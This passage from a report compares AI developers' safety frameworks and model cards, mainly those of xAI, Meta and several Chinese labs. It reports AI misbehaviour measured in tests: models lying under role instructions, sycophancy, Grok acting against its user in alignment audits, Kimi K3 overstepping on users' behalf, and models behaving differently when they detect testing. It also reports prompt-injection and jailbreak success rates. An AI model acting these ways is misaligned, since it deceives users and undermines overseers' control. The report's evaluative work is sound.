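| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 | 1.9% (new grading) | 67.4% |

### The draft framework and Grok 4

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the French summit that served as the Seoul deadline. In the draft, xAI (2025) named the tests it might use and gave example limits for each. On the VCT, for instance, the example limit was 15 percent, while expert virologists average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. But all the limits were placeholders, and xAI said it would set the real ones in a later version. It promised an update within three months and took more than six.

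The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". In a training-data disclosure attached to a later version of the framework, xAI (2025) put the start of Grok 4's training at about September 2024, five months before the draft. Read literally, the draft therefore covered neither Grok 4 nor Grok 3, which came out a week after the draft. The first flagship model it could have covered was Grok 4.1, which began training around May 2025, but the final framework had replaced the draft by the time xAI released that model.

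xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI did not respond when asked whether a card existed or would appear. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible". Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a card, though it could argue that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, whereas Grok 4 was xAI's flagship.

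Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI ran tests and failed to publish them, which is better than not testing, but his reply answered none of Marks's questions.

xAI published a card on 20 August, the same day as its final framework. The results suggest that Marks was right to ask about safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which repeats Grok 4's scores for comparison, gives it 60 percent on the VCT, against a human baseline of 22 percent. xAI treated scores like these as a reason to add filters for biological and chemical requests. For six weeks, then, the public had been using a model that outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology, and xAI had not told them.

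The safeguards were also late or weak. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post criticizing the framework and the card, reports no meaningful guardrails in Grok 4 at launch. Even after xAI published the card, the model answered a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, although it began refusing soon afterwards. The post also reports that xAI first named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester, then removed the name within about two days without changing the date on the card. xAI kept its claim that third-party tests had found Grok 4's hacking ability to be below a human professional's.

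### What the two numerical limits measured

The final framework replaced the example limits on what a model could do with two limits on how it behaves (xAI, 2025). A model was acceptable for deployment only if it gave dishonest answers to fewer than half of MASK questions and answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry.

MASK asks a model the same question twice. In one example, the instructions tell the model that it is a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and must convince tourists that a visit is a unique experience. A tourist then asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model the same question without the marketing role. The model has lied if it tells the tourist that the zoo has mammoths but denies it when asked neutrally.

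xAI used this test as its limit for loss of control, meaning the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that lies about mammoths is putting its instructions ahead of honesty, which is quite different from pursuing goals of its own. A model that did have hidden goals might well answer honestly on a test it recognised, and the mammoth question isn't hard to recognise as a test. xAI made a similar point in its framework, where it acknowledged that a model may change its behaviour if it can tell that someone is testing it.

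The limit of 1 in 2 is also looser than it sounds, because a model can avoid lying without being honest. It can dodge the question, refuse, or have no consistent belief to contradict. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on only 14 percent. A model could pass while lying on 49 percent of the questions and answering honestly on far fewer.

The limit on restricted queries at least addresses the right danger, but it's an average over a fixed list of questions, and a determined user will try more than once. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, the user would have a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, which can make matters worse, because someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it for the next question. The framework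 also doesn't specify whether the list includes jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past refusals.

Neither of xAI's limits resembles Halden's threshold, which concerned what its model could do with the refusals removed. Under its own limits, xAI could release a model of any ability as long as the model usually refused to use that ability.

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. xAI reported in the model's card that it was dishonest on 71.9 percent of MASK questions, but did not directly acknowledge that this was over its limit. It argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be true, but the limit made no exception for coding models. xAI's best defence was probably a more general clause in the framework, under which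 the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by "a particular benchmark", though a limit with that kind of exception can't do much to prevent a release.

The critics seem right that the two limits revealed little about safety. But the limits made a breach easy to see, which most frameworks do not. xAI had committed to a number and then published a worse one, so anyone who read both documents could tell that it had broken its commitment.

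### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

Grok 4.1 was the first flagship model for which xAI published a card on release day. According to the card, the version that reasons before answering was dishonest on 49 percent of MASK questions, up from 43 percent for Grok 4 and barely under the 50 percent limit. xAI used 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the model's underlying rate could have been at or above the limit. The model was also more sycophantic, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion 19 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for Grok 4.

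xAI also admitted a mistake in its earlier cards. It had presented its refusal results as covering several languages but had tested only the English prompts. Few readers could have discovered this for themselves, and the admission counts in xAI's favour.

Compliance with the other limit was harder to check. xAI reported that its input filter, which screens questions before the model sees them, missed 3 percent of restricted biology queries. When the testers added a prompt injection (text designed to fool the filter), the filter missed 20 percent. For chemistry the figures were 0 and 12 percent. If every missed query had led to an answer, xAI would have met its limit for plain queries and broken it for those with a prompt injection. But the model can still refuse a query that gets past the filter, and xAI didn't report how often restricted queries got past both.

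At the end of December 2025, xAI revised its framework to comply with SB 53. It kept both limits and adopted the law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. xAI's earlier definition started at 100 deaths.

The next card took the longest. xAI released Grok 4.20 in beta on 17 February 2026, according to the news article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, about two weeks after SpaceX bought xAI. The card followed 49 days later, on 7 April. That delay was longer than the one for Grok 4, and this time xAI had both a final framework and a legal duty to report. xAI could argue, as Google did of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a beta isn't a full release.

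xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was nonetheless its most informative on loss of control. It covers an automated alignment audit, in which one AI system invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave. The auditors checked, for example, whether Grok would act on its own against the people it was working for if it found evidence that they were doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14 percent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 22 percent for Grok 4.1. This is much closer to the behaviour that people worry about than a question about mammoths.

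Other results were worse, and xAI did little to point them out. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.20 complied 30 percent of the time, up from 14 percent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Attackers who planted instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 33 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. The card's table for these tests omits earlier models, so readers have to open the previous card to see the change. xAI said safety training had been able to "greatly improve" the model's resistance to attack.

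The card also shows signs of haste. xAI wrote that the model did worse than humans on a set of genetic cloning problems, but the table gives the model 67 percent and humans 60. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true. xAI also lowered Grok 4's reported VCT score from 60 to 55 percent without explanation. It wrote that its filter blocked "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge but gave no figure, so readers again couldn't check whether xAI had met its limit of 1 in 20.

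xAI apparently published a card for its next model, Grok 4.3, too, since Microsoft's *Grok 4.3*, a page in the company's catalogue of AI models, refers readers to one.

### Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and the missing thresholds

By summer xAI was calling itself SpaceXAI. On 8 July 2026 it launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as its first release since going public and acquiring Cursor, a maker of coding tools. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), published by Forkast, reported that the model had come out with no card and no safety results. In August, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called Grok 4.6 the second release in a row without a card.

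Forkast's articles appear to be machine-written, and the second charge was wrong. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, six days after the launch, so the first report was fair when it appeared. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, the day that model launched. The date doesn't prove that the public could find the card that day, so Forkast may have looked before it was easy to locate. But that doesn't excuse Forkast for repeating its claim about Grok 4.5 a month later.

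The bigger change was to the framework, a new version of which took effect on 30 June, eight days before the launch of Grok 4.5. xAI (2026) removed the limits on dishonest answers and restricted queries and put no other numbers in their place. It also dropped the section on public transparency, in which xAI had said only that it "may publish" certain information and would share test results "with relevant audiences" after major releases. xAI's framework never committed the company to publishing a card for each model.

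The new version is better in some respects. It follows the EU's Code of Practice in naming four main areas of risk, including harmful manipulation, and it makes testing a condition of public release. xAI also commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. But the document refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without specifying any of them.

This makes the two latest cards very hard to interpret. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent on the VCT, and SpaceXAI called its knowledge of dangerous biology "solid but sub-threshold". Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent, and SpaceXAI placed it below the "safety thresholds" in its framework, but the framework contains no figure to compare the score with. The example limit in xAI's first draft was 15 percent. The new cards also omit the human scores that earlier cards included, so they don't show that both models scored about three times as high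 as the experts.

A high score on a written test isn't enough to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, as Halden's case showed. SpaceXAI may have good reasons for calling its model "sub-threshold", and perhaps it has internal thresholds that regulators can see. But when a company gives that verdict on a model that has far outscored the experts, it needs to explain what would count as reaching the threshold.

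Coverage of loss of control also shrank. Neither card has an alignment audit like the one for Grok 4.20 or a test of manipulation, although the new framework lists manipulation as a main risk. The remaining tests mostly cover honesty and sycophancy. SpaceXAI also changed how it grades MASK so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying, and the reported dishonesty rate fell to 0.67 percent. There is a case for the change, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant is arguably just acting, but readers can't compare the new figures with the old ones. SpaceXAI also now tracks the result rather than using it to pass or fail a model.

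In other areas the new cards are more detailed. SpaceXAI measured hacking skills with its safeguards switched off, which better shows a model's full ability. For Grok 4.6, it also gave unnamed outside evaluators an unrestricted version so they could check its findings. The company has also corrected errors. Its first card for Grok 4.5 gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero on a hacking test because the model had refused to take part. SpaceXAI (2026) revised the card on 20 July, replacing the zero with 78.1 percent, a figure from Anthropic's system card, which left Grok 4.5 only slightly ahead at 80.4 percent.

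xAI introduced the Grok 4.20 card as an assessment of the model's safety, but SpaceXAI says the main purpose of the next two cards is to show where the models are most useful. For Grok 4.6, it reports that an early version spent five hours trying to speed up the software that runs it and tested 297 possible improvements, three of which are now used to serve Grok's users. The gains were small, at 1.5 percent for producing text and 3.1 percent for reading it. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as a danger to track, whereas SpaceXAI presents it as an achievement and does not include it among the four main risks in its framework.

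9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* reported that SpaceXAI puts Grok 4.6 level with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company can hardly argue that its models are too weak to need close scrutiny.

xAI published its first card and its final framework on the same day in August 2025, so the framework didn't necessarily prompt the card. Both may have been responses to criticism of Grok 4, or to the promise xAI had made at Seoul, which it was by then six months late in fully keeping. After that, the quality of the cards didn't closely match the state of the framework. xAI published its most prompt and candid card under the August 2025 version, and took longest to publish one under the version it had rewritten to satisfy the law. The latest cards came out quickly but rely on thresholds that nobody outside the company can see.

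### Meta, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before xAI's draft. Meta's framework was a finished policy covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta committed to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes the framework described. It also committed not to release a model that would significantly help bring one about but not uniquely enable it.

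Meta had already been reporting tests of this kind. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it published a long technical paper that described two trials with people. In one, 62 of its employees attempted hacking exercises with and without the model. In the other, pairs of participants drew up plans for fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either trial, and the paper described the methods in enough detail for readers to question them.

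Llama 4 was the first major test of Meta's new framework. Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and published a card the same day. The card has detailed scores for reasoning, coding and understanding images, but only a few paragraphs on dangerous capabilities. Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to see whether Llama 4 could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, but it gave neither the scores nor a conclusion. For cyberattacks, it concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but it did not include the results behind that conclusion.

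By this measure, Meta reported less after adopting a framework than before. It may have followed the framework carefully in private, since releasing Llama 4 implies that it judged the risks to be below its limits. But the missing results matter more for Llama 4 than for most models, because Meta let anyone download the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter later, as xAI did with Grok 4. Meta couldn't recall copies of Llama 4, and anyone with a copy could train away its refusals.

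Meta's reporting improved with Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, 14 months after publishing its first framework. Meta published a long Safety and Preparedness Report on the model, whereas it had offered only a few paragraphs for Llama 4. By June 2026 it had also replaced its first framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

Several other things had changed by then. In the summer of 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. California's SB 53 had taken effect, and the EU had begun to impose its own duties. Meta had also stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model. Any of these changes could have produced a fuller report, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The framework of February 2025 is the least likely explanation, because it was already in force when Meta published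 the thin card for Llama 4. The rewritten framework is a more plausible one, though the people who rewrote it may have wanted a fuller report anyway.

Meta seems to have kept publishing since. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns AI companies' system cards into trading cards, lists Muse Spark 1.2 and the separate Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark 1.3 in September. The entries don't show that Meta published each system card on release day or repeated its full set of dangerous-capability tests, but they make it less likely that the Muse Spark report was a one-off for the relaunch of Meta's AI business.

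## What developers without a framework publish

xAI and Meta each had a framework in some form and still published little about a major model. Developers with no framework tend to publish even less about danger. They are hardly secretive in general, since many write long reports on how they built a model and how well it performs. But the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found no risk assessment in the documents for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3. It looked for tests of help with weapons and cyberattacks, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour, and the one relevant number it found was a hacking score that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.

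Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, belongs in the same group. It did not sign the Seoul commitments, and METR did not include it in its December 2025 count of twelve companies with frameworks.

### Detailed reports with no safety section

DeepSeek published a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the preview of its V4 models. The company is unusually open about engineering. It describes repeated instability during training and the two fixes that helped, and admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work. But the table of contents lists no safety section. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics, long documents and software tool use, and none tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

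The models were capable enough to be worth testing. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, the larger model, trails the best closed models by about three to six months on reasoning. It puts even the smaller V4-Flash level with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tasks, and OpenAI and Google published dangerous-capability results for those two models.

Some of DeepSeek's results would be useful in a risk assessment, although the company presented them only as a sign of quality. V4-Pro solved 67 percent of 30 programming tasks from DeepSeek's own research and development work, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 70 percent. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. 52 percent said yes, and another 39 percent leaned toward yes. Anthropic surveys its staff on similar matters when it assesses whether a model could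 dangerously speed up AI research.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives scores on about 30 benchmarks but has no safety section and reports no results from dangerous-capability tests. Moonshot mentions that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. SpaceXAI similarly described Grok 4.6's work on its own software.

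The post comes closest to a safety finding in a short list of limitations, where Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises customers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. The warning is candid and useful, but Moonshot doesn't report how often K3 oversteps or how serious the results can be. xAI's alignment audit of Grok 4.20 came much closer to providing that kind of information.

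Moonshot promised more detail in a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), which it published on 27 July, 11 days after the launch. Z.ai also released GLM-5 before its technical report was ready. An early card for the model, copied in FriendliAI's *GLM 5*, ends with a note that the report is "coming soon".

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more about misalignment than its peers, but the Institute's own evidence lists misalignment as "Not Mentioned" for Qwen 3.5 Max. The credit may refer to other models or research. Either way, someone deciding whether to use Qwen 3.5 Max would not have found the information in its release documents.

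For some other models, the public record shows little more than that a card exists. The Free Systems website lists one for Mistral Medium 3.5 in May 2026. It also lists cards for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. Thinking Machines was also not on METR's list in December 2025, but it could have adopted a framework since.

A much larger sample suggests that the amount of safety information in a model card depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as of January 2026. Almost all had a card, and about three-quarters of the cards included some safety information. The number of safety-related words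 in a card was practically unrelated to the model's popularity and much more closely related to who developed it. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of these words, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

This only loosely fits the idea that developers with a framework document risks more fully. OpenAI has one, but documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models ranged from sparse to extensive, as it did for models from DeepSeek and Mistral. A word count also can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested it.

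### What a score of 43.2 percent leaves out

Z.ai published its technical report, *GLM-5*, on 17 February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report gives GLM-5 a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real open-source software. The full test has 1,507 tasks, so if Z.ai ran all of them, GLM-5 succeeded on about 650.

This score measures a potentially dangerous skill, but the Institute judged it "not related to risk assessment" because Z.ai presented it as one more benchmark result. Readers can't tell from it whether Z.ai thought the model would help a criminal, or what score would have led the company to add safeguards or keep the weights private. A score of 43.2 percent could be reassuring or alarming, depending on what attackers could already do without the model.

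Halden's score of 58 percent, by contrast, was part of a risk assessment, because the company had decided in advance what score would matter and had to act on the result.

Anthropic ran CyberGym on Claude Opus 4.7 and included it in a section on cyber risk, together with a test of attacks on the Firefox browser and a simulated attack on a company network by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It concluded that the model's hacking ability was roughly the same as its predecessor's. It didn't judge the model against a capability threshold, because its framework required no formal decision on cyber risk. OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.5, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity but below "Critical". It did so on the grounds that the model couldn't independently produce complete, working attacks on well-defended real-world targets, a claim that outsiders could test and might disprove.

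An ordinary benchmark score may in one respect be more trustworthy than the result of a danger test. Z.ai wanted customers to see a high score, so it had a strong reason to get the best performance it could out of GLM-5. A company testing for danger has a reason to stop early, as Halden could have done at 22 percent. The CyberGym score is therefore unlikely to greatly understate what GLM-5 can do, at least with the tools and settings Z.ai used.

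The score was soon out of date. By June 2026, the British and American government institutes regarded a later version, GLM-5.2, as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Z.ai's page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, refers readers to a blog post about GLM-5.2 and to the technical report for the original GLM-5.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

A developer that publishes no dangerous-capability results may have skipped the tests or kept the results private. Some non-adopters do appear to test. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 on which it ran its final round of safety evaluations, though the Institute found no details of those evaluations. Z.ai also answered the Institute's survey, unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

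Chinese developers may also have told their government things they haven't told the public. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to assess the security of many public AI services and file information with regulators. The public doesn't see the assessments, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could have documented its testing at length in a filing even if its public report doesn't mention it.

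But the filings probably wouldn't fill the gap in these reports. The Chinese rules concentrate on what a chatbot tells its users, including banned political content and discrimination. As of mid-2026 they did not require tests for catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without measuring whether its model helps people make weapons. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai promised more in voluntary Chinese commitments, but those don't oblige them to publish results.

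In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting exports of AI tools that help find security flaws. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reported that the draft was still open for public comment. If regulators decide that posting a model's weights online counts as an export, Chinese developers will need to know how well their models can hack before releasing them. In November the Chinese news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency intended to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Neither the draft nor the plan yet requires developers to publish test results.

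Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Chinese companies for leaving so much to the state, and described total reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". The criticism seems fair for companies whose models are within months of the frontier, but it doesn't apply only to Chinese ones. Mistral's public record was no fuller than DeepSeek's, and Mistral too may have told European officials more than it has published.

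Why a company publishes no test results matters little when comparing what companies publish, because outsiders have nothing to check whether or not it ran tests. But missing results don't prove that no testing happened. Dan Hendrycks offered no evidence when he said xAI had tested Grok 4, yet it turned out that the company had done at least some testing. DeepSeek may also have run tests that it hasn't published.

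### Testing a model that nobody can recall

Most of the main models from these developers have open weights, which partly makes up for the lack of published tests. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and test it without asking permission. They can also remove its refusals, which outsiders can't do with Claude or GPT unless the developer gives them special access. But a developer can't withdraw downloaded copies if a test turns out badly. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect or stop misuse of their models.

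Terms of use are little help. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but when Chae and colleagues collected their sample, neither the model cards nor the licences mentioned it. Most Qwen models have a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, so people could download one without learning about the policy.

Kimi K3 shows how much the timing of a test matters. Moonshot first offered the model only through its own services, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their test results on 23 July, while K3 was still available only from Moonshot. This was a week after launch, so people were already using the hosted model. But if the results had been alarming, Moonshot could still have delayed releasing the weights, a step that can't be reversed.

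*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

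The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

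Unlike Z.ai, the institutes explained what their numbers meant. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation was easier than real life because it had no active defenders and included a deliberate path to the target.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. An ordinary user could therefore get close to K3's measured ability, but would have to get past the safeguards to get the American models' higher performance. For an attacker, the practical gap between the models was probably smaller than the difference in their scores, even before Moonshot released K3's weights. TechInformed's *Open weight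 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released them under a custom licence. With the weights, attackers mainly gained the ability to run K3 on their own machines, where Moonshot couldn't monitor them or cut them off.

Governments had tested such models before. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. In July 2026 AISI, a British government institute, published tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using both short hacking exercises and simulated networks. The main result, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, was that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had shrunk that year. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is AISI's.) The public could learn more about both models'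 hacking ability from AISI than from the companies' technical reports.

Independent researchers have looked at a wider range of problems. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 for honesty, misalignment, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and knowledge with dangerous uses. It compared the version Moonshot hosts, which has a filter, with a copy of the weights running elsewhere without one. That is the right comparison for an open-weight model, because Moonshot's filter doesn't come with the weights. But the audit also turned K3's step-by-step reasoning on for the hosted version and off for the copy, so a difference between the two can't be attributed to the filter alone.

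Another developer has tested its competitors' models along with its own. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, has a section on safety. The researchers gave the K2-Horizon models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same 88 sets of safety tasks and scored more than 16,000 answers per model. They also ran the K2-Horizon models as agents on 311 tasks, some of which involved malicious requests or hidden instructions, and compared them with K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. The Institute of Foundation Models, which made the predecessor of K2-Horizon, was not among the twelve organisations with frameworks on METR's list, so a developer evidently doesn't need a framework to write a substantial safety section. However, these tests mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests, not how much harm it could do with its refusals removed.

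Outside testing has so far filled the gap more for some risks than for others. The government results for K3 cover only hacking, and the institutes called them preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Biology is harder for outsiders to cover because a trial like Halden's, with volunteers in a laboratory, takes money and specialist staff. Anyone can also download the model while the trial is still being planned.

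With open weights, the precautions that matter most are the ones a developer takes before release. When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports. Removing data suits open weights better than training a model to refuse, because a user can strip out refusals fairly easily but would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. Anthropic had experimented with something similar when it trained Claude Opus 4.7.

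Moonshot also gave a reason that sounds like the beginning of a framework. ChinaTechNews reported that the company wants to avoid publishing the weights of a model that hacks better than any existing one. Moonshot can hardly apply that rule without measuring how well its models hack, so it presumably does some testing for this.

The rule is a weak threshold because it depends on what other companies' models can do. By October, OpenAI had already released a model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, behind safeguards. Moonshot's rule would allow an open model that was almost as capable, since it would not extend the frontier, and anyone could then run that model without safeguards. Moonshot's motives are also unclear, because China had proposed its export controls a week earlier. Still, Moonshot held back a dangerous ability and publicly explained why, which is more than Meta did when it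 released Llama 4's weights, even though Meta had a framework in force.

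## What the published tests cover: a comparison of nine companies

The evidence on individual developers is uneven because journalists and critics have looked closely at some releases and barely at others. The AI Safety Index uses the same questions for every company it covers. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute compared five adopters (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) with four non-adopters (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral). Every adopter had published dangerous-capability results for the model under review in at least three of five areas. None of the non-adopters had published any as part of a risk assessment.

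The Institute's letter grades support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than the list of tests because they depend on who is on the panel and how strict the panelists are. DeepSeek's grade for risk assessment changed by a full letter between editions, although the Institute found no published tests either time.

### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. All the adopters except xAI answered the survey, and so did Z.ai. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and passed it to seven outside reviewers, who gave each company a letter grade in each domain they reviewed. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. The Institute turned the letters into numbers (from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F), averaged them within each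 domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

Risk Assessment is the domain most relevant to system cards. Three of its six indicators cover a company's own testing: which dangers it tests for, how it elicits a model's abilities, and whether it runs trials with people. The other three cover scrutiny by outsiders.

The table condenses the evidence on dangers and elicitation. "No" means that the Institute found nothing published.

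| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation | Elicitation described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, largely in an earlier model's report |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
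| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, honesty and sycophancy | No separate test | Only that it removed safeguards |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Excluding elicitation, the adopters have a "yes" in 21 of their 25 entries, and the non-adopters have none in their 20. The non-adopters would have one if Z.ai's hacking score were counted, but it wasn't part of a risk assessment.

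A "yes" can stand for very different amounts of testing. For hacking, xAI reported results on two existing benchmarks, one of knowledge and one of hacking puzzles. OpenAI also used puzzles, and it had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated networks and search for unknown flaws in widely used software such as browsers. A security company and the British and American government institutes also ran their own tests.

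Tests of models' ability to do AI research vary just as much. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of research problems that take a human engineer several hours each, and omitted the other two because they need internet access. Anthropic reported scores on several sets of tasks but didn't base its decision on them. It considered whether the speed of its models' progress had doubled for a sustained period, and it relied on a company official's judgment of whether Opus 4.7 could replace its researchers. Outsiders have little evidence they could use to challenge that judgment, though they can dispute the scores.

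### Where the adopters' tests fall short

The most common gap is in manipulation, the use of a model to change what people believe or do in harmful ways. The Future of Life Institute found no such tests for GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark, although OpenAI had published a persuasion rating for deep research in February 2025. The finding is slightly harsh on Meta, which tested Muse Spark for social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) but reported it as a cyber risk. xAI had tested Grok 4 for persuasiveness, according to the table in the institute's previous edition, but the only related tests for Grok 4.1 were of honesty and sycophancy.

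Anthropic and Google show that companies can test for manipulation. Anthropic had versions of Claude Opus 4.7 that did not refuse requests run two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to deepen political divisions. It concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the steps, although the model scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both tasks. Google ran a study with human participants to compare how much the model and material not produced by AI changed their beliefs. The largest effect was an odds ratio of 3.6, which means that if 20 in 100 people changed their minds without the AI, about 47 in 100 would with it. Google judged that this result was no worse than the previous model's and below its alert threshold.

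An effect that large makes the missing results from OpenAI and Meta look more serious, since both companies' chatbots have enormous audiences. Without a test, nobody outside the companies can tell whether their models are equally persuasive.

xAI's missing tests of automated AI research were among what one reviewer called "gaping holes" in its assessment. The company has since described Grok 4.6 speeding up its own software, so it can hardly treat the subject as irrelevant to its models.

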